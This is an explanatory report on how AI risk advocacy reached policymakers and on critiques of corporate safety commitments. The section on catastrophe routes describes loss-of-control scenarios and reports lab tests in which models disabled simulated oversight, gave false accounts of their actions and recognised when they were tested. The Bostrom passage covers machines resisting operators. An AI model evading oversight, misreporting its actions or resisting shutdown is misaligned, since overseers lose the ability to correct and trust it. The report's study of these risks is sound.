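# How AI risk advocacy entered mainstream policy debate, and the critique of corporate responsible-AI commitments

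## What are AI risk advocacy and responsible-AI commitments?

AI risk advocacy is organised work to convince the public and lawmakers that advanced artificial intelligence (AI) could cause a catastrophe and that governments should act to prevent one. Responsible-AI commitments are public promises by AI companies to develop the technology safely or ethically. Most are voluntary, meaning no law enforces them.

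The two subjects overlap because some companies both make the promises and pay for the advocacy. Anthropic, which develops the Claude models, publishes safety rules for itself and also funds Public First Action, a group that campaigns for AI safeguards. Anthropic (2026) reported donating $40 million to the group. Various critics suspect that the promises, and sometimes the advocacy too, benefit the companies more than the public.

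Most of the argument concerns frontier AI, meaning the most capable general-purpose models at a given time, and the few companies that build them. "AI risk" here means the possibility that these models cause a catastrophe, including human extinction.

### How advanced AI might cause a catastrophe

One route is misuse, in which a person or government uses AI to do deliberate harm on a scale previously out of reach. Biological weapons are the standard example. A model that can answer expert questions about pathogens and laboratory methods might help a novice overcome obstacles that used to require years of training. *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026), an evidence review that more than 100 experts helped to prepare, notes that several developers added safeguards to new models in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models could give such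 help. It is hard to assess how far the need for materials and equipment would still stop an attacker.

Cyberattacks are the other common example, and the evidence for this risk is firmer. Criminals and state-linked groups already use AI in their operations. In 2026 Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview found thousands of serious software flaws, including some in every major operating system and browser. Anthropic released the model only to selected defenders so they could repair the flaws first. The ability to find flaws helps both attackers and defenders, and Bengio and colleagues leave open which side will gain more.

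The other route is loss of control, which requires no malicious human. Bengio and colleagues define it as a situation in which AI systems operate outside anyone's control, and regaining control is extremely costly or impossible. Three things would have to come together:

- **Capability.** The systems can carry out long plans, evade monitoring and keep running when people try to stop them.
- **Propensity.** The systems actually use those abilities against their overseers. This becomes more likely if they are "misaligned", which means that their goals conflict with what developers, users or society intended.
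- **Opportunity.** People deploy the systems where they have enough access to do harm.

Laboratory tests have produced small-scale versions of some of this behaviour. Models told to reach a goal "at all costs" have switched off simulated oversight mechanisms and then given false accounts of what they did. Models also increasingly recognise when they are being tested, which makes tests a poorer guide to how they will behave in use. On evidence up to December 2025, Bengio and colleagues judged that AI systems could not yet cause a loss of control, partly because the systems failed at long tasks. That judgement may soon be out of date, because according to the same review, the length of task that AI agents could manage had been doubling about every seven months.

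Experts disagree widely about how likely any of this is. Some consider human extinction plausible, while others think AI will never acquire the necessary abilities, or that monitoring would catch dangerous behaviour in time.

### AI safety and AI ethics

Two research communities study what can go wrong with AI, but they disagree about which dangers to worry about and who is to blame. Suppose a company uses AI to screen job applicants. A researcher in AI ethics asks whether the system rejects qualified women, and who is responsible if it does. A researcher in AI safety is more likely to ask whether a far more capable successor would still do what its operators intended once they could no longer check its work.

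The two questions reflect different explanations of why AI systems fail. Roytburg and Miller (2025), in *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, describe safety researchers as tracing failure to a badly specified objective, where the system pursues a goal that is not quite what people meant. They therefore treat the problem as one of control. AI ethics researchers trace failure to the institutions around the system, which feed old inequalities into it and then apply them at scale. They see a problem of justice and ask whose interests the objective represents.

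Safety advocates tend to blame unsolved technical problems and competition, which pushes developers to put speed ahead of caution. Ethics advocates more often blame the companies themselves. Müller and Spielkamp, in *Focus Attention on Accountability for AI*, a position paper from the advocacy organisation AlgorithmWatch, focus on imbalances of power between corporations, governments and the people AI affects. Their examples include algorithmic discrimination, the conditions of workers who train AI, and the spread of data centres.

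Ethics researchers say that talk of extinction diverts money, talent and attention from harms that people, many of them marginalized, already suffer. Roytburg and Miller call this the "distraction argument". Safety researchers, in turn, complain that calls for justice or inclusion are often too vague for an engineer to act on.

The two sides argue more in public than in the research literature, where they mostly ignore each other. In *Bridging the Gap in the Responsible AI Divides*, Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh (2026) used a language model to classify 3,555 papers from the two fields. They found that 95.4% of the papers did not engage substantively with the dispute, and only 32 tried to discredit the other side. Roytburg and Miller mapped co-authorship across 6,442 conference papers and found that 83.1% of collaborations stayed within one community.

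The two fields overlap more than their labels suggest. Researchers in both worry about opaque systems and weak governance. *AI Safety for Everyone* (2025), a literature review, found a large body of safety research on practical problems in current systems, not necessarily connected to extinction. In this report, "the AI safety community" mainly means the part that stresses catastrophe, because that part built the advocacy campaigns.

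More camps have emerged in politics. Gage (2026) counts six factions in *The AI factions*, a guide to American AI politics. The most important new camp for what follows is the accelerationists, who want AI developed as fast as possible and oppose most regulation of it. Gage calls the faction closest to them the "Tech Right". The guide also describes "AI Populists", who see the problem as who controls AI rather than the technology itself.

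### Research, advocacy, lobbying and election spending

A group that worries about AI can publish research, try to persuade the public, press legislators to pass a bill, or spend money to elect sympathetic candidates. US tax and election law treats these activities differently, which is why one campaign often consists of several organisations with similar names.

Lobbying is narrower than advocacy. *Tax-Exempt Organizations Under Internal Revenue Code Section 501(c)* (Chung, 2024), a guide for Congress, describes lobbying as contacting legislators about legislation, urging the public to contact them, and arguing for or against legislation. Publishing a nonpartisan study or testifying at a legislature's formal request is generally not lobbying. An article that urges readers to respond to a policy position can count as lobbying even if it names no bill.

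A charity, known as a 501(c)(3) after its section of the tax code, may do research and public education freely. Donors can deduct their gifts from taxable income. In exchange, the charity must stay out of election campaigns entirely, and lobbying may not form a "substantial part" of its work. The phrase has no fixed meaning, but many charities can choose a numerical test instead. Under that test, a charity's tax-free limit for lobbying is 20% of its first $500,000 of spending, 15% of the next $500,000, 10% of the next $500,000 and 5% of the rest, up to a total of $1 million a year. A charity with a budget of $1.5 million could spend $225,000 on lobbying.

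A 501(c)(4) "social welfare" group can lobby without limit in support of its purpose. It can also take part in election campaigns, as long as that is not its primary activity. Its donors generally get no tax deduction.

A super PAC is a political action committee that spends money on elections. According to the Congressional Research Service's *PACs and Super PACs in Federal Election Campaigns* (2024), it may pay only for "independent expenditures", messages that urge voters to elect or defeat a candidate and that it does not coordinate with any candidate or party. An ordinary PAC can give each candidate up to $5,000 per election and accept up to $5,000 a year from each individual. A super PAC cannot give money to candidates, but it can raise unlimited amounts. Individuals, companies and unions may contribute to it, but foreign nationals and federal contractors, among others, may not, according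 to the Federal Election Commission's guidance *Contributions to Super PACs and Hybrid PACs*.

| Legal form | Lobbying | Election spending | Are donors' names public? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Charity, 501(c)(3) | Limited | None | Generally no |
| Social welfare group, 501(c)(4) | Unlimited, if it serves the group's purpose | Allowed, but not as the primary activity | Generally no |
| Super PAC | Not its function | Unlimited, if independent of candidates | Yes |

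Campaigners combine these forms. The Center for AI Safety (2025) is a charity, while the Center for AI Safety Action Fund is a 501(c)(4) that works on public policy. Public First Action is also a 501(c)(4). Axios' *AI safeguards group Public First Action says it has raised $80 million* (2026) lists three PACs linked to it: one for Republicans, one for Democrats and one for both.

Such combinations can hide where money comes from. A super PAC must name its contributors, but if a contributor is a 501(c)(4), the public sees the group's name and not its donors' names. Transformer's *AI safety PACs should be more transparent about who's funding them* calculated that Public First Action had passed at least $5.5 million from unidentified donors to super PACs. That money did not come from Anthropic, because the terms of its gifts rule out spending on elections. Industry-backed campaigners also use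 501(c)(4) groups.

### What companies promise

Corporate commitments come in three kinds, and they differ in how easily an outsider could tell that a company had broken one.

General principles are the loosest commitments. They state values, as Google's AI Principles did in 2018 when they said that AI should be socially beneficial. They owe much to the ethics community. According to *Studying People to Study AI* (2026), interest in AI ethics grew when deployed systems began to cause visible, documented harm, and researchers and policymakers responded by drafting high-level principles. Such principles guide judgement but rarely specify an action, so two people can disagree about whether a product complies.

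When companies make promises to governments, they usually name something they will do. In the White House commitments of July 2023, for instance, leading AI companies promised to have their systems tested before release, partly by independent experts. An outsider can at least ask whether the tests took place. But the promises are voluntary, and a government that accepted them cannot penalize a company for stopping.

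Frontier safety frameworks are the most detailed responsible-AI commitments. In them, a company writes down in advance which model capabilities would be dangerous and which safeguards it will apply if a model acquires them. Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy is an example. The commitments take an "if-then" form. For example, if tests show that a model could give a novice serious help with a biological weapon, the company must tighten security and block certain uses before it releases the model. A framework's strength depends on where the company sets the threshold, who runs the tests, and who may change the document. In a voluntary framework, the company decides all three. Bengio and colleagues count 12 companies that published or updated such frameworks in 2025, and add that a few jurisdictions have started to turn some of these practices into legal requirements.

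### What the critics say

Critics make three separate charges against these commitments, each based on a different account of what the company gains. People often treat the three as one charge.

Some critics call responsible-AI commitments public relations, meaning that they improve a company's image without changing what it does. Müller and Spielkamp argue that safety research allows AI companies to present themselves as responsible while they escape accountability for more immediate harms. Critics use the term "ethics washing" when a company displays principles or ethics boards that do not constrain it, and "safety-washing" when it misleads people into thinking that a product is safe or that safety is its priority. The public relations charge comes most often from the ethics community, but many safety advocates partly agree. The safety faction in Gage's guide wants binding rules for frontier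 companies now, which would make little sense if it trusted voluntary ones.

A different charge is that the promises serve investors. Critics who make this charge object to the choice of risk, even if the promise is sincere. Müller and Spielkamp reason that a company loses nothing in the near term by worrying about superintelligence, meaning AI that exceeds the best humans at nearly all intellectual tasks, because profits are safe if such a system stays under control and no longer matter if it doesn't. Limits on present harms, by contrast, could cost money this year. A stronger version adds that a reputation for safety attracts capital and customers, so the promise pays for itself. Critics of corporate power, chiefly on the ethics side, make this argument, and it fits the outlook of the AI Populists.

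The last charge is that companies make promises and warn of catastrophe to invite rules that favour them. Economists and political scientists call the result regulatory capture, meaning regulation that serves the firms it is supposed to restrain. Testing, audits and security programmes are expensive however many customers a company has. A law requiring them would therefore burden a large developer less than a small rival, and would burden a developer that already does the work voluntarily least.

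Accelerationists and their investors press this point hardest. According to Gage, the Tech Right believes that regulation entrenches incumbents and helps China. Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, says sceptics of regulation similarly expect rules to stifle innovation and concentrate the market, and it cites a UK parliamentary report that called the risk of regulatory capture "real and growing". Some people with no stake in a rival company share the suspicion. Citation Needed, which tracks technology companies' political spending, reports that critics have suggested Anthropic promotes policies that would benefit its own business.

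The public relations charge and the favourable-rules charge imply opposite responses to a bill that would make a company's promises compulsory. A company that made the promises only for show should resist the bill, while one that made them to shape the rules should support it. But support alone proves little about its motive, because a company that sincerely believed in the danger would also support the bill.

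## How did worry about advanced AI gain followers before 2023?

Worry about advanced AI predates the groups that campaign on it. In 1960, the mathematician Norbert Wiener warned that more capable machines would bring a catastrophe of machine dominance closer (quoted in Tech Policy Press' *Contesting AI Safety*). For the next forty years, almost nobody worked on the problem full time.

In 2000 Eliezer Yudkowsky, a self-taught writer on AI, co-founded the Singularity Institute, which was renamed the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) in 2013. It studied how to build an AI system that is smarter than its makers but has goals they would still endorse. The philosopher Nick Bostrom gave the subject a place at a university by founding the Future of Humanity Institute at Oxford in 2005. Oxford closed the institute in 2024. Few people worked on the subject, and they relied on a small number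 of donors. Coefficient Giving's *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence* identifies Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype, as a major donor to MIRI who went on to co-found the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk (CSER) at Cambridge and the Future of Life Institute in Boston.

Bostrom's book *Superintelligence* (2014) took the argument to a wider public. Its best-known illustration is a machine whose only goal is to make paperclips. The machine would make more paperclips if it had more raw material and if nobody could switch it off, so a capable enough machine would have reason to seize resources and resist its operators. Bostrom argued more generally that almost any goal gives a system these same reasons, so choosing a harmless-sounding goal is no protection. In *AI Safety with Shazeda Ahmed*, an episode of the philosophy podcast Overthink, the hosts say the book had a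 big influence on Elon Musk and others in the technology industry.

### The Puerto Rico meeting and the 2015 letter

In January 2015 the Future of Life Institute, then less than a year old, brought these writers together with people who were building AI. The programme in the institute's *AI safety conference in Puerto Rico* (2015) shows how carefully the organisers mixed the two groups. The scientific committee included all three founders of DeepMind, Google's research director Peter Norvig, and Stuart Russell of Berkeley, who had written the standard AI textbook with Norvig. The sessions began with law, economics and the labour market. Bostrom, Tallinn and Musk did not speak on whether an "intelligence explosion" was science or fiction until the second afternoon, with Yudkowsky on the panel. The organisers admitted no reporters, and nobody could share a participant's remarks without permission.

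The publicity came afterwards, through an open letter. On 11 January CSER's *Open Letter for Robust AI Research* (2015) reported more than 70 signatories, including Russell, Stephen Hawking and the president of the main American association of AI researchers. The total later passed 8,000. The letter did not mention extinction. The research agenda published with it, which *Research priorities for artificial intelligence* quotes, recommended studying how to maximise AI's benefits "while avoiding potential pitfalls". A researcher who found Bostrom's scenario absurd could comfortably sign the letter. The signatures therefore show broad support for safety research but are poor evidence of how many researchers feared a catastrophe.

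They did help to raise money. Within days Musk gave the Institute $10 million, explaining in Robohub's *Elon Musk donates $10M to keep AI beneficial* (2015) that leading researchers were saying AI safety was important and that he agreed. But Musk was already involved. He had spoken at the meeting, signed the letter and served as an adviser to CSER.

The Institute then invited research proposals and received nearly 300. Open Philanthropy, a funder just entering the field, described the competition as offering the first set of grants explicitly meant for mainstream academic work on AI safety. It judged that Musk's money would leave good proposals unfunded, so it added $1,186,000. Dario Amodei, who now runs Anthropic, was one of the advisers who reviewed applications for Open Philanthropy. The 37 winning projects shared about $7 million, according to Fortune (2015). MIRI won a grant to study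 superintelligent systems, while other projects dealt with explaining AI decisions, the economic effects of AI and keeping weapons under human control. The largest institutional award was probably £1 million for the Future of Humanity Institute and CSER, which the University of Oxford announced in *Elon Musk funds Oxford and Cambridge University research* (2015).

Open Philanthropy noted that cutting-edge topics such as deep learning were somewhat under-represented in the competition. That gap looks larger now that deep learning is the method behind today's frontier models. Open Philanthropy suspected that advice to keep budgets below $100,000 had put off some strong applicants.

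Some of the people at the meeting soon became developers of frontier AI, so from the start there was overlap between those who warned about advanced AI and those who built it. Musk and another participant, Ilya Sutskever, helped found OpenAI that December. *Activism by the AI Community* (Belfield, 2020) lists OpenAI among the new groups meant to understand and shape AI's effects on society, alongside two centres of AI ethics, the Algorithmic Justice League and the AI Now Institute.

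### How experts and officials answered

Many prominent researchers were unimpressed. In 2015 Andrew Ng, then chief scientist of the Chinese search company Baidu, compared worrying about evil AI with worrying about overpopulation on Mars. The comparison implies that the danger is remote and that nobody can do useful work on it yet. The grants could succeed only if useful work was already possible. Russell later compared developing AI to planning to move humanity to Mars without considering what people will breathe there.

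The US government's answer was closer to Ng's, though more polite. In 2016 the White House held five public workshops on AI and received 161 responses to a request for comments. That October the National Science and Technology Council's *Preparing for the Future of Artificial Intelligence* (2016) concluded that long-term concerns about superintelligence "should have little impact on current policy". Officials reached that conclusion in three steps:

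1. General AI, meaning a system at least as capable as a person across the full range of cognitive tasks, was at least decades away. The covering letter called it very unlikely within 20 years.
2. In the near to medium term, the right policies were almost exactly the same whether or not the fears were justified.
3. The best preparation was therefore to tackle existing security, privacy and safety problems, while paying for some research on longer-term capabilities.

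The second step matters most, and it depends on the first. A government loses little by dealing with ordinary software failures and waiting if general AI is decades away. But if it might arrive in ten years, officials could want rules that ordinary failures would never justify, such as compulsory tests for dangerous capabilities. A footnote in the same document gave expert estimates ranging from 2030 to centuries away, which is weak support for a firm conclusion.

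MIRI's *White House submissions and report on AI safety* (2016) nonetheless called the result "very promising", because the officials had acknowledged the discussion and recommended research on longer-term capabilities. In *White House OSTP Report Underestimates the Impact of AI* (2016), Bill Hibbard, who had been at the Puerto Rico meeting, mocked the officials for repeating a comparison between AI and advances in mobile computing. He suspected that they knew better and did not want to alarm the public.

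### The Asilomar principles and the California resolution

The Future of Life Institute's next meeting, in January 2017 at Asilomar in California, produced 23 principles. Some were uncontroversial statements about transparency and shared benefits. Others expressed the community's central fears as professional duties to avoid cutting corners on safety to win a race, to plan for catastrophic risks in proportion to their expected impact, and to place strict controls on recursive self-improvement, in which AI systems build better AI systems. Research leaders at DeepMind, Facebook, Apple and OpenAI endorsed the principles.

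In April 2018, Kevin Kiley, a Republican member of the California State Assembly, introduced a resolution to endorse the Asilomar AI Principles. He told Techwire, a news service covering California's government technology, that legislators had so far considered AI only in a limited way, although it would soon affect almost every area of policy. According to Plural Policy's *ACR 215* (2018), the resolution had 73 sponsors and passed its final vote on 30 August. The Future of Life Institute's *State of California Endorses Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) announced that the Senate vote was unanimous.

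The California Legislature's *23 Asilomar AI Principles* (2018) expresses support for the principles as "guiding values" for AI development and related policy. The unanimous vote put the legislature on record in favour of principles that mention superintelligence, in the state where many leading AI companies are based. The resolution created no duty, regulator or penalty, so legislators gave up nothing by voting for it. The vote therefore shows that the subject had become respectable, but not that California was ready to regulate. The Assembly voted 74–0 for a nearly identical resolution in August 2023, according to Plural Policy's *ACR 96* (2023). An Assembly analyst wrote that the principles remained as relevant as when they were developed.

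### What philanthropy built

The AI safety field came to depend heavily on funding from Open Philanthropy, which directed the giving of Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook, and Cari Tuna. Open Philanthropy renamed itself Coefficient Giving in November 2025. In the announcement, Coefficient Giving (2025) says it "jumpstarted" the field of AI safety and security, beginning in 2015.

The organisation's leaders were not convinced at first. Holden Karnofsky, who led its work, published a critical assessment of the Singularity Institute in 2012. In *Three Key Issues I’ve Changed My Mind About*, Karnofsky (2016) put the risks of advanced AI first on the list. The case rested on three tests the organisation applies to every cause: how much is at stake, how little money others already give, and how much a donor could achieve. In *Potential Risks from Advanced Artificial Intelligence*, Karnofsky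 rated AI risk extremely high on the first, high on the second and reasonable on the third. The obscurity that made other funders wary counted in the cause's favour under the second test.

The early grants went to universities. In 2016 Open Philanthropy gave $5.5 million to launch Russell's Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley, its biggest grant in the field at that point (Lifeboat Foundation, *More Concern From Silicon Valley Donors About the Risks of Artificial Intelligence*, 2016). In January 2019 it gave $55 million over five years to found the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a think tank at Georgetown University in Washington.

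CSET was a different kind of institution from MIRI. Its first director, Jason Matheny, had run the US intelligence community's research agency, and the founding team included veterans of the CIA, the Pentagon and the Department of Homeland Security. Helen Toner, its director of strategy, came from Open Philanthropy. Open Philanthropy explained the choice on its grant page, *Georgetown University — Center for Security and Emerging Technology*. It thought security officials often paid too much attention to technological superiority and too little to accidents and arms races, and that they would take advice from people they considered credible. It later applied similar reasoning when it funded fellowships that placed technology specialists in congressional offices.

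The same page lists premature regulation as a risk of the grant. Open Philanthropy worried that CSET might do harm by drawing officials' attention to AI too early, and it had expressed a similar worry about the 2015 research grants. This counts against the idea that the field's main funder was trying to bring in AI rules from the beginning, though it isn't evidence about the companies' motives.

CSET reports that it grew to more than 50 full-time staff, with total funding of over $100 million for 2019 to 2025. Open Philanthropy spent about $336 million on AI safety as a whole between 2017 and 2024, or 12% of its giving, according to the best available estimate, an outside figure from the web forum LessWrong repeated by Longterm Wiki, an online reference work. AI safety gained academic standing more slowly than it gained money. *AI Development for the Public Interest*, a 2021 paper on AI's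 social risks, still called it a "nascent research community" with no independent conference.

### How the community forms and spreads its beliefs

The most detailed outside study of this community is *Field building and the epistemic culture of AI safety* (Ahmed, Jaźwińska and colleagues, 2024), by five researchers then at Princeton. They asked how the community's members develop and maintain their shared beliefs. The work began in 2022 with the FTX Future Fund, the charitable fund of the cryptocurrency entrepreneur Sam Bankman-Fried. The researchers looked at who was doing AI safety work, then analysed four places where the community produces and passes on its ideas: web forums and career advice, AI forecasting, research papers, and prize competitions. *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* (2026) classes the study as an ethnography, a method based on close observation of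 a group's behaviour.

Ahmed and colleagues describe how a computer science student typically becomes involved. The student joins a campus group, reads *Superintelligence*, follows the forums and takes a job at a company that builds language models, while reading safety papers that other members post online. Many recruits also belong to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with a given amount of money or time. Many accept longtermism, the view that the welfare of people in the distant future should weigh heavily in decisions today. On this view, even a small chance of human extinction is an urgent problem because extinction would prevent all those future lives.

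In the Overthink interview, Ahmed added that recruits came mostly from a few disciplines, such as computer science, mathematics, physics and philosophy, and had read much the same books. They often published on forums without peer review and built quickly on one another's posts. The community also set up its own funders, think tanks and polling organisations, whose results reached journalists and officials. Ahmed did not consider this an abuse of those institutions, since other movements had long used them the same way. Ahmed is not a neutral observer, however, as she has held a position at the AI Now Institute and said in the interview that institutions had fallen for "hype".

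Insiders agree with much of this description but judge it differently. Open Philanthropy wrote openly about "field-building" and argued that private donors had to fund it because companies gain from advancing AI while other people bear much of the risk. Belfield, a researcher at CSER, also used the term "epistemic community", but to explain success. Belfield defines the community more broadly, including AI ethicists and campaigners against autonomous weapons. Belfield argues that experts persuade governments when an issue is new and uncertain and when they have access to decision-makers, get involved before positions harden, and are more united than their opponents. Belfield's model is the group of nuclear scientists and strategists who helped bring about the 1972 Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty.

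The two accounts disagree about unity. Belfield counts it as a strength, while *Epistemic Norms for AI Safety and Alignment Research* uses the Princeton study to warn of monoculture, in which close networks and shared jargon keep ideas from being challenged. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety’s insularity* allows for both views, suggesting that researchers who built their own intellectual world left behind academia's problems and perhaps some of its strengths.

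Neither account can settle whether the fears are justified, because a true belief can spread through campus groups and grants as easily as a false one. The Princeton findings do weaken the community's agreement as evidence, since a thousand people who read the same few books, and often relied on the same funders, support a conclusion less strongly than a thousand who reached it separately. An official who hears from several of their organisations may be hearing the same argument repeated.

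Belfield predicted in 2020 that as AI became more familiar, the terms of the debate would become fixed and the issue would become more political. The community would then find it harder to exercise influence, though it was unlikely to lose the opportunity entirely.

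## What brought AI risk to lawmakers in 2023?

OpenAI released the chatbot ChatGPT on 30 November 2022. Less than six months later, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, was advising US senators on how to regulate AI, and within a year the British government had hosted an international summit on the most serious risks from AI. In 2016, White House officials had judged that such risks should barely affect policy because they thought general AI was decades away. That estimate became harder to accept without question once legislators could try ChatGPT for themselves.

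### The pause letter

OpenAI released its GPT-4 model on 14 March 2023. The first organised response was the Future of Life Institute's *Pause Giant AI Experiments* (2023), an open letter dated 22 March. Its signatories asked every AI lab to stop training systems more powerful than GPT-4 for at least six months, but did not ask for a halt to AI research in general. They wanted the pause to be public and verifiable and to include all the key developers, and they wanted governments to impose it if the labs could not arrange it quickly. Labs and outside experts would use the time to write shared safety rules, and independent experts would audit compliance. The signatories also called for new regulators, tracking of large computing clusters, watermarks on AI-generated material and liability for harm.

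Fortune (2023) counted more than 1,100 signatories to the open letter in the first days, including Elon Musk, the Apple co-founder Steve Wozniak and the heads of two AI developers, Stability AI and Conjecture. Stuart Russell also signed, as did Yoshua Bengio, who had shared the 2018 Turing Award for work on deep learning. The Institute now counts 31,810 signatures. PC Gamer's *That Musk-signed open letter calling for a pause on AI development* reports that a few early signatures were fake, including those of Xi Jinping and Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, and that Musk's foundation was the Institute's largest listed donor in 2021, at about $4.2 million.

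No leading lab announced a pause. Altman told senators in May that OpenAI was not training GPT-5 and had no plans to start within six months, but he rejected a pause of fixed length and preferred audits and safety standards that a model must pass. Josh Hawley, a Republican senator, asked each witness about the letter, which he described as a moratorium on all further AI development. Gary Marcus, an emeritus professor at New York University who had signed it, corrected him. Marcus said he supported the letter in spirit and mainly wanted to stop companies releasing systems to a hundred million people without outside review. As in 2015, the many signatories disagreed about a good deal.

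### Hinton leaves Google

On 1 May the New York Times reported that Geoffrey Hinton, who had shared the Turing Award with Bengio and LeCun, had resigned from Google. In the BBC's *AI 'godfather' Geoffrey Hinton warns of dangers as he quits Google*, Hinton said that chatbots were not yet more intelligent than people but soon might be. One reason he gave was that many copies of one model can each learn something different and share it at once, as if 10,000 people all knew whatever any one of them had learned. He also feared that someone would let machines set their own intermediate goals, and that a machine might then decide it needed more power. Bostrom had made much the same argument in 2014.

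Hinton warned about AI's dangers but opposed a pause. He expected more benefit than harm in the short term and thought China would take the lead if American labs stopped. He told Google in March, the month of the pause letter, that he was leaving, according to Popular Science's *‘Godfather of AI’ quits Google to talk openly about the dangers*. He was 75 and said it was also time to retire. His warning made it difficult to dismiss people worried about AI as not understanding the technology, since he had helped invent it.

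### The Senate hearing of 16 May

Hendrix's *Transcript* (2023) shows how members of a Senate Judiciary subcommittee understood the subject two weeks later. The subcommittee's Democratic chairman, Richard Blumenthal, opened the hearing by playing a clone of his voice reading remarks that ChatGPT had written. Hawley said they could not have held the hearing a year earlier, because the technology had not yet "burst into public consciousness".

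Altman proposed licensing and testing for models above a certain level of capability. Senator Dick Durbin said he could not recall large companies ever coming to the Senate to plead for regulation. Christina Montgomery of IBM, however, wanted rules for particular uses of AI and saw no need for a new agency.

Extinction barely came up at the hearing. Blumenthal read out an old remark of Altman's that superhuman machine intelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's continued existence, then suggested that Altman might have been thinking of jobs. Altman answered by talking about jobs. Marcus pointed out that unemployment was not Altman's worst fear, and Altman then said he feared that the industry would "cause significant harm to the world". Near the end, Hawley listed the dangers he had noted: lost jobs, invaded privacy, manipulated behaviour and opinions, and damaged elections.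 Altman said they had spent most of the time on current risks, which he called appropriate.

Senators repeatedly brought up social media. Blumenthal, Durbin and Chris Coons all said that Congress had failed to regulate it in time and must not repeat the mistake with AI. That regret gave them a reason to act on AI that didn't depend on concern about superintelligence.

### The extinction statement

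The Center for AI Safety published its one-sentence *Statement on AI Risk* on 30 May. It said that reducing "the risk of extinction from AI should be a global priority" alongside other dangers such as pandemics and nuclear war. It proposed no pause, law or agency, so people who disagreed about all three could sign. Hinton signed although he opposed a pause, and so did Altman, who had criticised the March letter. Bengio, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Dario Amodei of Anthropic also signed. Goudarzi (2023) reported more than 350 names on the day. *Statement on AI Extinction*, the announcement on the forum LessWrong, mentions executives from Microsoft and Google but notes that Meta was absent. The Center confirmed signatures by email or personal contact, according to its *AI Extinction Statement Press Release*, and so avoided the embarrassment of the pause letter.

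The organisers wanted to create common knowledge. An expert who privately fears a catastrophe may keep quiet to avoid looking foolish, but a public list shows each expert how many others share the fear. The organisers also hoped to bring the subject further into the "Overton window", the range of ideas that politicians can discuss without ridicule. They did well by that standard. The 2015 letter had avoided the word "extinction", but *Big bang, low bar* recounts that the question of extinction had reached the White House, 10 Downing Street and the European Parliament before the Bletchley summit.

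### Governments respond

In July, leading AI companies made voluntary safety promises to the White House. The Senate majority leader, Chuck Schumer, decided that ordinary hearings were too slow, so he and three other senators arranged nine private "AI Insight Forums". *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) lists who attended. The first forum, on 13 September, brought Altman, Musk, Mark Zuckerberg and 19 others before more than 65 senators. Every guest raised a hand when Schumer asked whether the government should regulate AI.

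President Biden signed an executive order on AI on 30 October. It required developers of the most powerful models to report safety test results to the government, and it also dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and lost jobs. Two days later the British summit opened at Bletchley Park, where 28 countries, including the United States and China, signed a declaration that the most capable models could cause catastrophic harm. The summit came closer to the AI safety community's agenda than any other government event that year. Three of its four roundtables on risk concerned catastrophic dangers, and the fourth covered democracy, human rights and fairness. The organisers reasoned that national laws and existing international talks were better suited to present harms.

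The eighth Insight Forum, on 6 December, was about "doomsday scenarios". Schumer began by giving each of the 17 participants up to thirty seconds to state their "p(doom)", the probability that general AI would be disastrous for humanity. Malo Bourgon, who ran MIRI, put it in double digits. He argued in *Written statement of MIRI CEO Malo Bourgon to the AI Insight Forum* (2023) that humanity should expect to lose control of the future to very capable general systems. Several others answered zero. Russell told Miller that almost all of those who did had a financial interest in AI. Schumer said some participants were less alarmed than he had expected, according to Axios' *What to know about the last Senate AI forums of this year* (2023).

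An institute that had been marginal for two decades was now advising the Senate's leader, but only two senators besides the hosts attended any part of the session.

### Which explanation fits best?

ChatGPT is the most likely explanation for the timing. Famous scientists and technology founders had signed an open letter in 2015, and Altman's remark about the greatest threat to humanity was years old by the time Blumenthal read it out, but neither had led to Senate hearings. ChatGPT was new in 2023, and Hawley said it had made the hearing possible. It explains less well what lawmakers discussed. A chatbot that writes fluent falsehoods naturally raises worries about elections and jobs, and the senators did bring these up, but it is a less obvious reason to ask 17 people for the odds of doom.

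The scientists help to explain why lawmakers took up AI risk in 2023, though the technology had changed the scientists' minds too. Bengio said he signed the pause letter because of an "unexpected acceleration" in AI systems. Organised advocates wrote both texts, gathered the signatures and had institutes ready when governments wanted experts to invite. Without the eminent signatories, the advocates would probably have received the same polite hearing as in 2016. Company chiefs also surprised senators, as Durbin's reaction shows, because businesses rarely ask for regulation. Their request had that effect whether or not their reasons were selfish.

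Mass public pressure is a weaker explanation for lawmakers' attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, tested messages on 1,063 people and concluded that communication about extinction had not produced sustained mobilisation. Nearer harms, such as lost jobs and damage to mental health, worried participants more than extinction did. Lawmakers seem to have heard about extinction risk mainly from experts and executives.

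Dates alone cannot separate these causes, because GPT-4, both statements, Hinton's resignation and the hearing all fell within eleven weeks. Comparisons could do more:

- If the technology was enough, legislators in countries with many ChatGPT users but few safety groups should have started discussing extinction at about the same time.
- If advocacy mattered, legislators who met campaigners should have raised the subject sooner than similar colleagues who did not.
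- If executives made the difference, mentions of extinction should have risen after they spoke up in May, and lawmakers should have cited them as the reason.

Senator Martin Heinrich helped found the Senate's AI caucus in 2019, three years before a fellowship funded by Open Philanthropy placed a staff member with him. Müller and Spielkamp see the fellowship as a direct channel of influence, since Heinrich later co-hosted the Insight Forums, but his earlier interest in AI shows why even detailed evidence of contact needs care. On present evidence, lawmakers paid attention when they did because of the technology, and advocates with famous allies got extinction onto the agenda.

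### The distraction objection

Some AI ethics researchers saw that success as the problem. The first reference in the pause letter is a 2021 paper on the harms of large language models, known as "Stochastic Parrots". On 31 March, its listed authors objected to the letter in *Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots* (Gebru, Bender and colleagues, 2023). They agreed with some of the letter's proposals, such as watermarking, but called it dangerous to "distract ourselves with a fantasized AI-enabled utopia or apocalypse". They wanted attention on exploited workers and stolen data, synthetic media that reproduces oppression, and the concentration of power in a few hands.

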